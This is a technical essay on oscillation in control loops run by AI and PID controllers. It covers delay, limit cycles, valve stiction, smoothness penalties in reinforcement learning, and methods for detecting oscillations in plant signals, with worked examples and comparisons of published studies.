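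Phase margin alone doesn't determine how much delay a control loop can tolerate. Mirkin compares two loops that both have a phase margin of 135°, one of them 100 times faster than the other. The slow loop tolerates a delay of 23.6 time units and the fast one only 0.236. A delay that nobody noticed when an operator adjusted a valve every 15 minutes can therefore matter once software adjusts it every few seconds.

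### Correcting the same error twice

An AI controller that chooses setpoints might act every ten minutes and leave the rest to the PID loops. Let e(n) be the error at interval n, and suppose the AI shifts the setpoint by k times the error it measures. If each correction took full effect within one interval, the next error would be (1 − k)·e(n), and k = 1 would remove the error in a single step. If the AI receives the result one interval late, however, the error follows

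e(n+1) = e(n) − k·e(n−1)

An initial error of 10 then develops like this:

| Interval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| k = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 |
| k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| k = 1.2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 |

Suppose the AI corrects a fraction k of the measured error at each interval, using a measurement that is one interval old. If k is between 0 and 1, the error dies out, and below 0.25 it does so without oscillating. At k = 1, the error cycles every six intervals, or once an hour if the AI acts every ten minutes. Above 1, it grows by a factor of about √k per interval. Correcting the whole error would be ideal without the delay. With the delay, the AI makes the full correction at interval 1 and again at interval 2, because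 the measurement it uses still shows the old error.

Gatel, Dupuy and colleagues (2026), in *Picometre-scale real-time drift correction in TEM and STEM by dynamic control*, describe the same two causes in an electron microscope whose software moves the specimen to cancel drift. The loop oscillates if each correction is too large because the calibration underestimates how strongly the stage responds, or if a new correction starts before the last one shows in the image. They require the interval between corrections to be at least the sum of the measuring, computing and response times. In a plant where the analyser takes 4 minutes, the software takes 10 seconds and the temperature needs 12 minutes to settle, that interval is at least 16 minutes and 10 seconds.

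### Why some oscillations stop growing

In these equations, an oscillation keeps a constant size only at one value of the gain. Plants rarely operate at that value, but their oscillations often hold steady anyway. This can be caused by a steady external disturbance or by a limit cycle, in which something in the loop stops the swings from growing or dying out.

Saturation is the simplest case. Suppose the heating loop has a gain of 10, above its limit of 8, and the valve rests half open. A tiny temperature swing grows, and once the error reaches 5°C, the valve is fully open or fully closed. A larger error cannot produce a larger correction, so the effective gain falls as the swing grows further. The swing stops growing at about 7°C either way, where the effective gain has fallen to 8. This steady swing could look like a loop on the edge of stability, but the controller's gain is 25% too high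 and only the valve's limits contain the swing.

Stiction, friction that makes a valve stick and then jump, can cause a limit cycle even when the gain is moderate. Siraskar (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, simulates a valve that stays put until the command differs from its position by 8.4 units, then jumps to within 3.5 units of the command. If the units are percentage points and the valve is at 40% when the process needs 42%, the controller slowly raises its command to 48.4%, and the valve jumps to 44.9%. That is too far, so the controller lowers the command to 36.5%, and the valve jumps back to 40%. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without the valve resting at 42%.

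In a PID controller, the accumulated error causes the slow rise and fall. Siraskar's learned controller also receives the accumulated error as an input, so it could do the same. Siraskar cites an estimate that valves cause 30% of oscillation problems in process loops. *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)* (2026) trains a test for sticking valves (stiction) on simulated loops that oscillate because of stiction, tight tuning or external disturbances, since these causes can produce similar trends.

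### Steep responses to small changes

A PID controller has the same gain everywhere, but a neural network's gain is the slope of its output at the current readings, so it can change as the readings change. For example, a learned controller might move the steam valve by 1 point per degree over most of its range, but by 10 points per degree within 0.25°C of the setpoint. Its average response would look gentle, but the loop would be unstable at the setpoint. The temperature swing would grow until it left the steep region for part of each cycle, then settle at about 0.4°C either side of the setpoint. Engineers who tested the controller only with large disturbances could easily miss the oscillation.

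Steepness also amplifies sensor noise. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects:

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J·ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖·‖dε/dt‖

Here a is the action, s the true state, ε the sensor noise and J the matrix of slopes of the policy (the learned rule that turns readings into actions). The first term is the policy's response to real changes, and the second bounds its response to noise. With a slope of 10, noise of 0.1°C moves the valve by 1 point at every reading. This jitter wears out the valve even if the loop is stable. Lowering the noise will stop the jitter, but an unstable loop keeps oscillating even with a perfect sensor.

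Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, also attribute rapid oscillation to policies that are too sensitive to small changes in the state. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces the problem to the critic, a second network that guides the policy's training by estimating the long-term reward of each action. If a small change in the state sharply changes which action the critic rates best, the policy learns to change its actions abruptly. Smoothing the critic alone produced actions about as smooth as those from methods that constrain the policy directly.

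Ahn and colleagues measured how much worse this can become on real equipment. They trained a robot arm in simulation to reach a target and hold its position. A policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed within 10 cm of every target in simulation, although its actions were already jerky. On the real arm, it oscillated more widely and succeeded on only 3 of 36 targets, while a version trained with a smoothness penalty succeeded on 26. A robot arm moves far faster than a distillation column, but jerky actions that seem harmless in a simulated process may still cause problems in the real one.

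### Rewards that ignore movement

Reinforcement learning does not discourage a controller from moving a valve unless the reward function penalises movement. Siraskar's controller received a reward that rose as the reciprocal of the flow error, with a penalty only for leaving the permitted flow range. Halving an already tiny error roughly doubled the reward, so constant small corrections may well have increased the total. The controller settled in about 220 seconds, against 700 for a tuned PID controller, but it left a small ripple in the flow that the PID controller did not.

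To find the cause, Siraskar cut the delay and the valve friction to a hundredth of their original values, separately and together. The ripple disappeared when both were low, and the delay had the larger effect. Siraskar concludes that reinforcement learning does not itself introduce the oscillation. That seems too generous to reinforcement learning, since the PID controller operated with the same delay and friction and produced no ripple. However, the PID controller also had a noise filter that the learned controller lacked.

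Siraskar also fitted linear models to the plant and the learned controller and calculated a gain margin of 10.9 dB (a factor of 3.5) and a phase margin of 68°. Both margins satisfy the textbook rules, but the loop still rippled. A linear model averages over valve sticking and places where the network's output changes steeply with its input, so good margins calculated this way cannot rule out a small limit cycle.

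Designers can subtract a movement penalty from the reward. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) considers two forms, the size of each change and its logarithm, to protect valves and dampers from rapid switching. *ADAPT* (2026) uses both forms for heating and cooling equipment, and *HOFLON* (2025) penalises the squared change in a simulated paper machine. The choice matters, as a comparison of one large move with ten small ones shows:

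| Penalty on a change Δ | One move of 10 points | Ten moves of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Size, \|Δ\| | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + \|Δ\|) | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Square, Δ² | 100 | 10 |

The logarithmic penalty discourages constant small adjustments but tolerates an occasional large move. The squared penalty tolerates small adjustments and discourages large moves. It also penalizes a slow swing much less than a fast one of the same size, so training might slow an oscillation instead of removing it. Ahn and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that penalties in the reward can increase oscillation when rewards are rare.

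### Policies that switch fully on and off

An on-off policy is the extreme case of a steep response. If the heating controller opened the valve fully below the setpoint and closed it fully above, the temperature would swing by about 8°C either way every 3.6 minutes, and changing the setpoint would not stop the oscillation. Automatic tuners deliberately cause a smaller version of this cycle to measure the ultimate gain and period.

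*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) shows that the training algorithm can determine whether a controller learns to switch between off and full power. It compares two controllers for a simulated heat pump, trained with the same reward, which penalised discomfort, electricity use and compressor starts. Both could choose any capacity from 0 to 100%. The PPO controller was off for 61% of the colder of two 14-day tests and 82% of the milder one, and otherwise tended to run at full power. The controller trained with SAC, an algorithm that rewards varied actions during training, never switched off.

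| Compressor starts per day | Built-in controller | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder test | 1.07 | 4.29 | 0 |
| Milder test | 1.50 | 2.64 | 0 |

Charging a controller for each compressor start does not guarantee that it will switch less often. Here the charge was only €0.0133 per start, the price of a €2,000 compressor spread over 150,000 starts. At that rate, PPO's cycling in the colder test cost less than 6 cents a day.

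SAC's count of zero compressor starts is also less impressive than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues counted the compressor as running at any command above 0.1% of capacity, but they note that real variable-speed units cannot run steadily below about 10 to 20%. SAC's average command in the milder test was 9.8%, so a real unit would probably have had to switch off for much of that time. SAC also used 53% more energy than the built-in controller in that test. Although SAC removed the starts, its commands changed more from step to step than the built-in controller's in both tests.

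### Missing delays, inner loops and retraining

A controller trained in a simulator that leaves out a delay learns to rely on a stability margin that the plant does not have. In the heating example, a controller trained without any data delay could learn a gain of 4 and perform well in every simulated test, but on a plant with a 30-second data delay it would produce growing swings from the first disturbance. A simulator that omits valve friction also fails to reproduce the stick-and-jump cycle. Siraskar's ripple vanished when delay and friction were both nearly absent, so a simulator without them would not have shown it.

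Where the AI acts on the plant also affects stability. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that sets only the supply-water temperature of a heating system with one that also sets fan airflow directly. When an AI sends setpoints to a PID loop, that loop's settling time adds delay to the AI's own control loop. If an engineer later retunes the PID loop to settle in 20 minutes instead of 8, an AI acting every ten minutes starts to correct errors that the PID loop is still removing. The AI then becomes the delayed supervisor in the table above, even though its software has not changed.

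Fixed rules around the AI can also contribute to an oscillation. The same review describes a simulated air-handling unit whose learned controller was rewarded only for holding 22°C, while a separate rule increased ventilation whenever carbon dioxide would exceed 1,000 parts per million. The rule guarantees air quality whatever the controller does. But if the controller keeps reducing ventilation to save heat and the rule keeps restoring it, the fan could repeatedly slow down and speed up near the carbon dioxide limit. The controller's reward does not encourage it to stay clear of that limit.

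Retraining on the controller's own records can raise the gain. Suppose that opening the steam valve by 1 point adds 1°C. During a cold spell that would have lowered the temperature by 3°C, the controller opens the valve by 4 points and the temperature rises by 1°C. A model without a measurement of the cold spell will attribute the whole 1°C to the valve and learn an effect of 0.25°C per point. The retrained controller will then move the valve four times too far. If it was meant to correct half of each error with a one-interval delay, its real k is 2 instead of 0.5, and the error grows by about 41% per interval. Small deliberate valve movements, unrelated to the weather, would let the model learn the true effect, but they would also slightly disturb the process.

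### What smoothing achieves

Researchers have tried several ways to smooth learned controllers. CAPS, introduced in 2021, penalises differences between a policy's successive actions and between its actions in similar states. L2C2 (2022) adapts the range of states that count as similar. LipsNet (2023) uses the network's structure to limit how sharply its output can change with its input. Grad-CAPS (2024) penalises changes in the rate of movement, so steady movement incurs little penalty. Kwak and Hwang's method treats states as similar if they could follow from the same previous state.

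Most of these studies use a smoothness score based on the frequencies in the action signal:

score = 2/(n·f_s) × Σ Mᵢ·fᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the strength of the signal at frequency fᵢ, f_s is the sampling frequency and n is the number of frequencies. A lower score means smoother action. Ahn and colleagues penalised only the difference between successive actions and increased the penalty gradually, so that the policy could learn the task first. Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, this cut the score by 63% on average without reducing task performance. Noisy readings reversed much of this improvement. On a simulated hopping robot trained with SAC, smoothing cut the score from 1.51 to 0.26 with clean readings. At the highest noise level, the smoothed policy scored 1.43 and the unsmoothed policy 2.50.

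In Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty applies to the change in action, to the change in that change, or to the third difference, known as jerk. In a simulated two-zone building, the jerk penalty reduced equipment switching by 60%. On four standard simulated tasks it also gave the lowest jerk, but average reward fell by about 30% on two of them:

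| Penalty | Running robot: jerk | Running robot: reward | Lander: jerk | Lander: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.81 | 1,052 | 2.52 | 204 |
| First difference | 2.81 | 990 | 2.22 | 102 |
| Second difference | 1.73 | 937 | 1.50 | 185 |
| Third difference | 1.44 | 725 | 1.05 | 230 |

The comparison favours the jerk penalty because the team measured success by jerk and gave all three penalties the same weight. For a command that alternates between +1 and −1, the squared first difference is 4 and the squared third difference is 64, so the jerk penalty was effectively 16 times stronger than the first-difference penalty against the fastest oscillations.

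The jerk penalty is much weaker against slow oscillations. For a swing that takes 60 steps, it is about 8,000 times smaller than the first-difference penalty. The smoothness score has a similar bias because it weights each swing by its frequency, so an hour-long cycle counts about a sixteenth as much as a 3.6-minute cycle of the same size. These experiments are therefore good evidence that penalties reduce jitter and rapid switching, but weak evidence that they prevent the slow oscillations typical of setpoint control.

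Rate limits, like the one on the hotel controller's valves, also restrain slow swings least. At 2 points a minute, a valve can swing only 1.8 points either way in a 3.6-minute cycle, but 30 points in an hour-long one. A limit that is constantly active also makes the valve lag behind the command by up to a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The heating loop at a gain of 4 has room for only 27° of extra lag, so a large disturbance could push the valve against its rate limit and start an oscillation that a small disturbance would not.

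## Detecting an oscillation in plant signals

Process plants typically have 500 to 5,000 control loops, according to *Detecção e diagnóstico de oscilações em malhas de controle* (2019), a Brazilian doctoral thesis. Operators can't follow the trend of every loop, and their screens often show only a bar for the current value. In *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools*, Hägglund describes a paper mill where the concentration of a pulp stream had swung by a few percent for a long time without the operators noticing. Plants therefore need an automatic test that runs on every loop.

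### Adding up the error between zero crossings

Many such tests derive from the one in *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops* (Hägglund, 1992), which needs no tuning by the operator. In an oscillating loop the error crosses zero twice per cycle. Between one crossing and the next, the detector calculates the integrated absolute error (IAE), which is the area between the measurement and the setpoint:

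IAE = ∫|e| dt

This area is small under good control because the error is small and changes sign often. An error of 0.2% that lasts 15 seconds adds only 0.05 %·minutes. The area is much larger when the controller takes several minutes to correct a disturbance.

For a sine wave of amplitude a and frequency ω, the area under each half-period is 2a/ω. Hägglund uses this area as the limit, with a as the smallest amplitude worth detecting and ω as the loop's ultimate frequency, ω_u. The 1992 report sets a at 0.5% of the signal range, and the later paper uses 1%.

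An area above the limit indicates a disturbance, but it takes many of them close together to indicate an oscillation. The detector counts them in a variable x that slowly decays, so that old disturbances lose their weight:

```
every h minutes:
    if e has kept its sign:
        area = area + |e| * h
        hit = 0
    else:
        hit = 1 if area > limit, otherwise 0
        area = |e| * h
    x = (1 - h/T_sup) * x + hit
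    if x > 10:
        raise the alarm and reset x to 0
```

The supervision time T_sup, which sets how fast old hits fade, is 50 ultimate periods. Each hit adds 1 however large the area, so a single big upset cannot trigger the alarm.

Take the heating process from the previous section, 1/(s+1)³, which has an ultimate frequency of √3 radians a minute and an ultimate period of 3.63 minutes. With a = 0.5%, the settings are

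limit = 2 × 0.5 / 1.73 ≈ 0.58 %·minutes

T_sup = 50 × 3.63 ≈ 181 minutes

A steady swing of 1% at the ultimate period has an area of 1.15 %·minutes per half-period, twice the limit, so every half-period counts as a hit. Because x loses about 1% of its value between hits, it is 9.6 after ten half-periods and 10.5 after eleven, which triggers the alarm after about 20 minutes.

Hägglund concentrates on swings near the ultimate period because the loop handles them worst. The controller corrects slower disturbances and the process itself smooths out faster ones, but feedback can amplify those in between. The range has to extend to slower swings as well, because a sticking valve can cause them. For a valve with pure static friction under a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term), the report derives a period of

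T = 2Tᵢ × (2/(K·Kₚ) − 1)

where K is the controller gain, Kₚ the process gain and Tᵢ the integral time, which sets how fast the accumulated error acts. One paper-mill flow loop had K = 0.19, Kₚ = 3 and Tᵢ = 2 seconds. The formula gives 10 seconds, and the measured period was about 12, more than three times the ultimate period of 3.5 seconds. Lowering the gain, which is how engineers often respond to an oscillation, would only have made this one slower.

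The ultimate period is often unknown, so Hägglund uses the controller's integral time instead, since the two are similar in a well-tuned loop. They can differ greatly in a badly tuned one. The same flow loop had an integral time of 34 seconds before engineers retuned it, and using that value would have made the limit almost ten times too high.

The method has long been used in industry. At a carton-board mill in Frövi, Sweden, it ran on more than 91% of the control loops, and maintenance staff worked from a list of the ten that oscillated most. In the pulp loop, it raised an alarm after about three minutes of data. ABB built it into two of its controllers, where an alarm also switches off automatic retuning, an early case of a detector automatically restricting an adaptive controller. Without this restriction, the controller could respond to a sticking valve as if the gain were too high and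 detune itself.

### The cost of a faster alarm

Twenty minutes is acceptable for a maintenance tool, but it may be too long for deciding whether to keep an AI controller in charge. With a gain of 11, the heating loop's swings grow by 20% every half-period, so after eleven half-periods they are 1.2¹¹ ≈ 7.4 times as large. If the instrument's range is 100°C, a swing of 0.6°C, which is barely large enough to count, grows to 4.5°C in that time.

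Lowering the alarm threshold from 10 to 4 makes the alarm sound earlier, at the fifth half-period, when the next swing is only 2.5 times the first. But ordinary disturbances can then trigger it as well. Suppose the feed changes every half hour and each change produces one large area. With a supervision time of 181 minutes, x never exceeds 6.6, so a threshold of 10 gives no false alarms, while a threshold of 4 gives one at every sixth feed change, or about every three hours.

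Cutting the supervision time in proportion, to 73 minutes, prevents this because x then stays below 3. The shorter time doesn't help when an upset dies out in a series of swings. At a gain of 4, the heating loop is stable, and each half-swing is 62% as large as the one before. A brief upset of 5°C produces half-swings of 5, 3.1, 1.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5°C, all large enough to count. The fast detector raises an alarm on the fifth, even though the loop is settling.

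The detector can be late to catch slow oscillations, or miss them entirely. Hägglund calculates that it covers periods up to ten times the ultimate period, which means up to 36 minutes here. At that limit, x decays by almost 10% between hits and takes 31 half-periods, more than nine hours, to pass the alarm threshold of 10. If an AI makes the temperature swing once an hour by moving the setpoint, x levels off at 6.6 and never triggers the alarm.

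Grosfils and Kinnaert (2002), in *Tuning Issues in Loop Monitoring*, replace the ultimate period with three values an operator can choose directly: the smallest amplitude a, the shortest period T_min and the longest period T_max. The limit becomes a·T_min/π, and the supervision time for ten hits is 5·T_max. They also lower the threshold to about 6.6, the value x would reach after ten hits at the longest period, so that the decay no longer delays the alarm by hours.

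In an industrial loop with an integral time of 60 seconds, the original settings would have missed an oscillation because they required five full cycles within 50 minutes and its cycles were too slow. With T_min set to 25 minutes and T_max to just over four hours, the method found it. Running the test on a moving window also showed when an oscillation had ended, which plant staff would need to know before returning control to an AI.

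### Distinguishing growing from dying swings

The detector counts a swing of 2°C the same way whether the previous one was 1°C or 4°C. The damping ratio ζ supplies the missing information. If A₁ and A₂ are successive peaks on the same side of the average, one full cycle apart, then

δ = ln(A₁/A₂)

ζ = δ / √(4π² + δ²)

A positive ratio means the oscillation is dying out, zero means it is holding steady, and a negative ratio means it is growing. For the heating loop:

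| Gain | First peak | Next peak on the same side | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0°C | 1.9°C | 0.15 |
| 8 | 5.0°C | 5.0°C | 0 |
| 11 | 2.0°C | 2.9°C | −0.06 |

Noise makes a single pair of peaks unreliable. At a gain of 11, successive peaks on alternate sides might be 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.5 and 4.1°C. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the second peak to the first is 0.18. If noise gives each peak a standard error of 0.2°C, this logarithm has a standard error of 0.13, so it is weak evidence of growth. For the fifth peak and the first, the logarithm is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.11, which is strong evidence. The five peaks span only six and a half minutes, so this test can detect a growing oscillation well before the count reaches ten.

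An error in the average can make a growing oscillation appear to decay. If the true average is 1°C above the assumed one, the first two peaks appear to be 3.0 and 1.4°C. Measuring each swing from peak to trough avoids this problem, because a constant offset cancels.

A damping ratio ζ near zero does not identify the cause, because it can come from a steady external disturbance or from a gain well above the stability limit, as in the earlier example where only the valve's limits stopped the swings from growing. In the second case, ζ is negative while the swings are still growing, so a detector should keep the lowest value it has calculated since the oscillation began, as well as the latest one.

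### Autocorrelation

Sensor noise is a weakness of any test that uses zero crossings of the raw signal, because it adds extra crossings near the centre line and splits one large area into several small ones. Autocorrelation reduces the problem. It measures how closely a signal resembles a copy of itself shifted by a time τ:

r(τ) = Σ y(t)·y(t+τ) / Σ y(t)²

where y is the signal with its mean removed. Random noise doesn't resemble a shifted copy of itself, but a regular oscillation does whenever the shift is a whole number of cycles. If a sine wave of amplitude 1 is buried in independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the oscillation is hard to see in the raw data. In the autocorrelation, it appears as a fairly clean wave between about −0.33 and 0.33.

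A method from 2003 by Thornhill, Huang and Zhang tests whether the zero crossings of this wave are evenly spaced. It calculates

regularity = mean interval / (3 × standard deviation of the intervals)

and reports an oscillation if the result exceeds 1. Intervals of 1.8, 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 minutes give 7.2 and a period of about 3.6 minutes. Intervals of 0.5, 3.1, 1.2, 4.0 and 0.9 minutes give 0.4. In random noise, the mean and the standard deviation of the intervals are about equal, so the expected value is one-third.

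The decay-ratio method, which Miao and Seborg published in 1999, measures how fast the oscillations in a signal's autocorrelation shrink as the time lag increases. Slow decay indicates a persistent oscillation. But if the period varies, cycles far apart in time no longer line up, so the autocorrelation decays even if the process keeps oscillating with the same amplitude.

Both methods can fail when the signal has a trend, because a signal that climbs all day resembles its shifted copy for hours and its autocorrelation may not cross zero at all. Regularity also does not measure size, so a perfectly even swing of 0.01% can score higher than an uneven one of 10%. Neither method can distinguish growth from decay, because a recording played backwards has the same autocorrelation. An oscillation whose amplitude doubles over an hour therefore gives the same result as one whose amplitude halves.

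### Spectral peaks and frequency bands

A Fourier transform splits a signal into sine waves of different frequencies, and an oscillation appears as a peak. The tallest peak is often the wrong one, because slow drift also produces a tall peak. *Towards Intelligent Control Loop Fault Diagnosis in Process Industries* (Bansal, 2026) gives an example in which the true period was 60 samples, but the strongest component had a period of 1,639 samples and was more than four times as strong as the correct one. Bansal ranks the components by f²·S², where f is frequency and S is strength, which picks out the correct one. On 3,027 simulated regular oscillations, this ranking found the period to within 5% in 99.3% of cases, compared with 92.2% for ranking by strength alone.

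The formula is designed to rank fast oscillations above equally strong slow ones. An oscillation with a one-hour period would have to be more than 16 times as strong as one with a 3.6-minute period to rank equally. This makes the formula a poor choice for an AI that adjusts setpoints every ten minutes, because the oscillations the AI causes are likely to be slow.

An approach that needs less computation is to filter the signal into a few frequency bands and raise an alarm when the energy in one of them is unusually high. Power-grid operators rely heavily on such detectors, typically with four or five bands. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Setting RMS Energy Bands for Detecting Oscillations*, show how much the boundaries between bands affect detection. In their simulation, most of the normal variation was slow, and they added an oscillation at 1.6 Hz. With the boundary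 between two bands at 1.85 Hz, the oscillation shared a band with the slow variation. Moving the boundary to 1.35 Hz put the oscillation in the quieter band above. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, this more than doubled the detection rate for some amplitudes, though the smallest oscillation remained almost undetectable.

The same reasoning applies to a plant, where oscillations have periods of minutes or hours instead of fractions of a second. If one band covers all periods longer than 30 minutes, daily changes in throughput and weather can hide an hour-long cycle caused by the AI. A separate band for periods of 30 minutes to two hours would expose it.

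A rule from grid monitoring can also reduce false alarms. In *A Real-time Robust Low-Frequency Oscillation Detection and Analysis (LFODA) System*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2018) report an oscillation only if its frequency stays about the same in two consecutive windows of data. They tested the rule on two years of recordings from a large Chinese utility. The software reported more than 20 events in the first couple of months without the rule, most of them shorter than a second, but only ten in the whole two years with it. Replaying the recordings confirmed all ten. They don't report how many real oscillations the rule discarded.

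Checking for this consistency in a plant takes time. If an oscillation has a one-hour period, a window that holds three cycles lasts three hours, so two separate windows take six. Overlapping windows are faster but share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Bian and colleagues also found that stale data repeated by a faulty link can look like an oscillation, so the timestamp checks on incoming readings should run before the oscillation check.

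### Wavelets and mode decomposition

Autocorrelation and Fourier methods summarize a whole window of data, so an oscillation that occurs only in the last quarter appears weak. Wavelet analysis compares the signal with short wave packets of different lengths and shows when oscillations of each period were present. *Detection and Diagnosis of Oscillations in Process Plants* used wavelet analysis to find several simultaneous oscillations in data from chemical plants.

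Empirical mode decomposition splits a signal into oscillations without assuming fixed wave shapes. It traces one curve through the signal's peaks and another through its troughs, subtracts their average from the signal, and repeats until only the fastest oscillation is left. Then it removes that oscillation from the original signal and starts again on the remainder. Drift ends up in the last component, so trends distort the result less than they distort autocorrelation.

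The weakness of decomposition methods is mode mixing, in which one oscillation spreads over two components or two oscillations share one. *Improved oscillation detection via noise-assisted data analysis* uses a version that decomposes several signals together, with noise added to help keep the components separate. These methods are useful to an engineer studying a complicated record, but using them as an automatic alarm involves more calculation and more choices that can go wrong.

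### Classifiers trained on artificial signals

Each of these tests relies on a rule, and real signals deviate from such rules in many ways. *Oscillation Detection in Process Industries by a Machine Learning-Based Approach* (2019) argues that writing rules for every case is almost impractical, and instead trains a neural network on artificial examples. The labels for artificial signals are known with certainty, whereas industrial data are scarce and people have to label them by eye.

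Bansal's network was trained on 100,000 artificial signals with regular oscillations, irregular oscillations or none. Its 802 inputs come from around the main peak in two spectra, one of the signal and one of its autocorrelation. The method ignores peaks that correspond to fewer than 2.5 cycles in the record, which removes most slow drift but means that detecting an oscillation with a one-hour period takes at least two and a half hours of data.

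The network correctly classified 96.6% of 10,000 further artificial signals. On 93 industrial loops, its accuracy fell to 86.0%, or 89.2% when scored only on whether each loop oscillated. It found 71 of the 76 oscillating loops but also reported oscillations in 5 of the 17 steady loops.

The 29% false-alarm rate matters more than the overall accuracy. Bansal cites estimates that 30 to 41% of industrial loops oscillate. In a plant where 350 of 1,000 loops oscillate, the network would flag about 327 of the oscillating loops and 191 steady ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. The 29% figure is rough because it is based on 17 steady loops, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 10% and 56%.

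### How the methods compare on industrial data

The broadest comparison is a two-part study, *Oscillation detection in process industries*. In the first part, Dambros, Trierweiler and Farenzena (2019) reviewed the published methods and evaluated ten of them. In the second part, Dambros, Trierweiler and colleagues (2019) used two collections of industrial data, one from the literature and one from a refinery, and recommended combining the results of several methods. The Brazilian thesis, which also covers ten methods, concludes that their accuracy was still unsatisfactory, mainly because industrial signals vary so much.

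A smaller test shows why a combination can help. Tikkala, Zakharov and Jämsä-Jounela (2014), in *A method for detecting non-stationary oscillations in process plants*, compared four methods on 35 industrial signals, of which 27 oscillated. Their own method estimates a moving baseline from recent peaks and troughs, subtracts it and then tests whether the zero crossings are regular. It uses medians so that a few odd intervals do little damage. The last two rows of the table combine the team's individual results, and a detection with the wrong period counts as a miss:

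| Method | Oscillations found, of 27 | False alarms, of 8 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity of IAE | 5 | 0 | 37% |
| Modified IAE | 10 | 0 | 51% |
| Autocorrelation | 21 | 5 | 69% |
| Baseline removal | 22 | 0 | 86% |
| Autocorrelation or baseline removal | 26 | 5 | 83% |
| Autocorrelation and baseline removal | 17 | 0 | 71% |

The two best methods failed on different signals. Baseline removal found a clear oscillation on a rising trend that autocorrelation missed. Autocorrelation found an oscillation with heavy noise around the centre line that baseline removal missed. Accepting an alarm from either method therefore finds nearly every oscillation but keeps all the false alarms from both. This rule suits a list for maintenance staff, who can look at each trend. For stopping an AI controller, the better rule depends on whether a needless stop is worse than a missed oscillation.

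The figures for baseline removal probably overstate how well it works. Tikkala and colleagues left out signals with sudden steps or too few cycles, and most of those that were pure noise. They tested only eight steady signals, so a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 30% would still have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms. The low score for IAE doesn't show how well Hägglund's alarm works, because the team scored a regularity index instead of counting areas above a limit, as the alarm does.

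Newer classifiers score higher, though the comparisons are rough. On 63 loops from the same industrial collection, Bansal reports 95.2% for the neural network and quotes earlier results of 90.9 to 94.4% for image-recognition networks, 73.4 and 81.3% for two decomposition methods, and 75.8 and 78.3% for two methods based on autocorrelation. The last four percentages don't match any whole number of loops out of 63, so they probably come from slightly different sets. The choice of loops affects the score, since the network that reached 95.2% on 63 loops scored 89.2% on all 93. All these tests used complete recordings, and none measured how soon after an oscillation started the alarm would have come, which is what matters when a controller has to be stopped.

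### Changes for an AI controller

Hägglund's method assumes integral action, the part of a PID controller that keeps correcting until the average error is zero. A learned controller may have nothing equivalent. Suppose it leaves the temperature 2°C above the setpoint on average, with swings of 1.5°C either side. The error then ranges from 0.5 to 3.5°C and never crosses zero, so the detector misses the oscillation.

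Hägglund handles loops without integral action by measuring the signal's swing from its slow average, and Grosfils and Kinnaert also subtract the average error. The averaging time must be at least as long as the slowest cycle of interest. If the detector subtracts the average of the last ten minutes, only about half the amplitude of an hour-long cycle remains.

When the AI chooses setpoints, the error in the PID loop beneath it is misleading. If the AI moves a setpoint up and down by 5 points every hour and the PID loop follows it closely, the error stays small while the process swings by 5 points. The detector can also raise false alarms. If the AI adjusts a setpoint every ten minutes for good reasons and each adjustment briefly produces a large area, x passes 10 after 14 adjustments. The detector should therefore test the setpoint and the process variable themselves, each measured from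 its own slow average.

The AI also has no integral time to calculate the settings from, and its gain can change with conditions. *Adaptive Control Strategy for Constant Optical Flow Divergence Landing* (Ho, de Croon and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple case, a drone that lands using the ratio of its vertical speed to its height. The same change in speed has twice the effect on that ratio at half the height, so a fixed gain that works high up causes oscillation near the ground. The drone detects its own oscillation at the start of the landing, sets its gain accordingly and lowers the gain as it descends. A plant's AI controller could likewise oscillate at low throughput but not at high throughput, or oscillate with a different period at each.

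Grosfils and Kinnaert's settings suit this situation because they require only a range of oscillation periods. An AI that acts every ten minutes cannot reverse its command more than once per interval, so its shortest cycle is 20 minutes. With T_min at 20 minutes, T_max at two hours and a at 1 point, the limit is 6.4 point-minutes and the supervision time is ten hours. An oscillation with a one-hour period would raise the alarm after eight half-periods, or four hours.

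Four hours is a long time to wait for the count's alarm if the swings are growing. In the earlier example of a supervisor that corrects 1.2 times the measured error one interval late, the error peaks at 10, then at 14 in the opposite direction, then at 19.1. A damping ratio of −0.10 can be calculated at the third peak, about an hour after the first. By the time the count raised its alarm, the swings would be about eight times their original size. The damping ratio is therefore the better early warning for slow setpoint control, while the count is better for finding steady oscillations.

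The AI's commands are worth testing separately because they can reveal an oscillation sooner than the process variable. At a gain of 11, a temperature swing of 0.1°C moves the valve by 1.1 points. If the swings grow by 20% per half-period, the temperature swing takes another 14 minutes to reach 0.5°C. But the same gain amplifies sensor noise, so the commands need filtering before the test.

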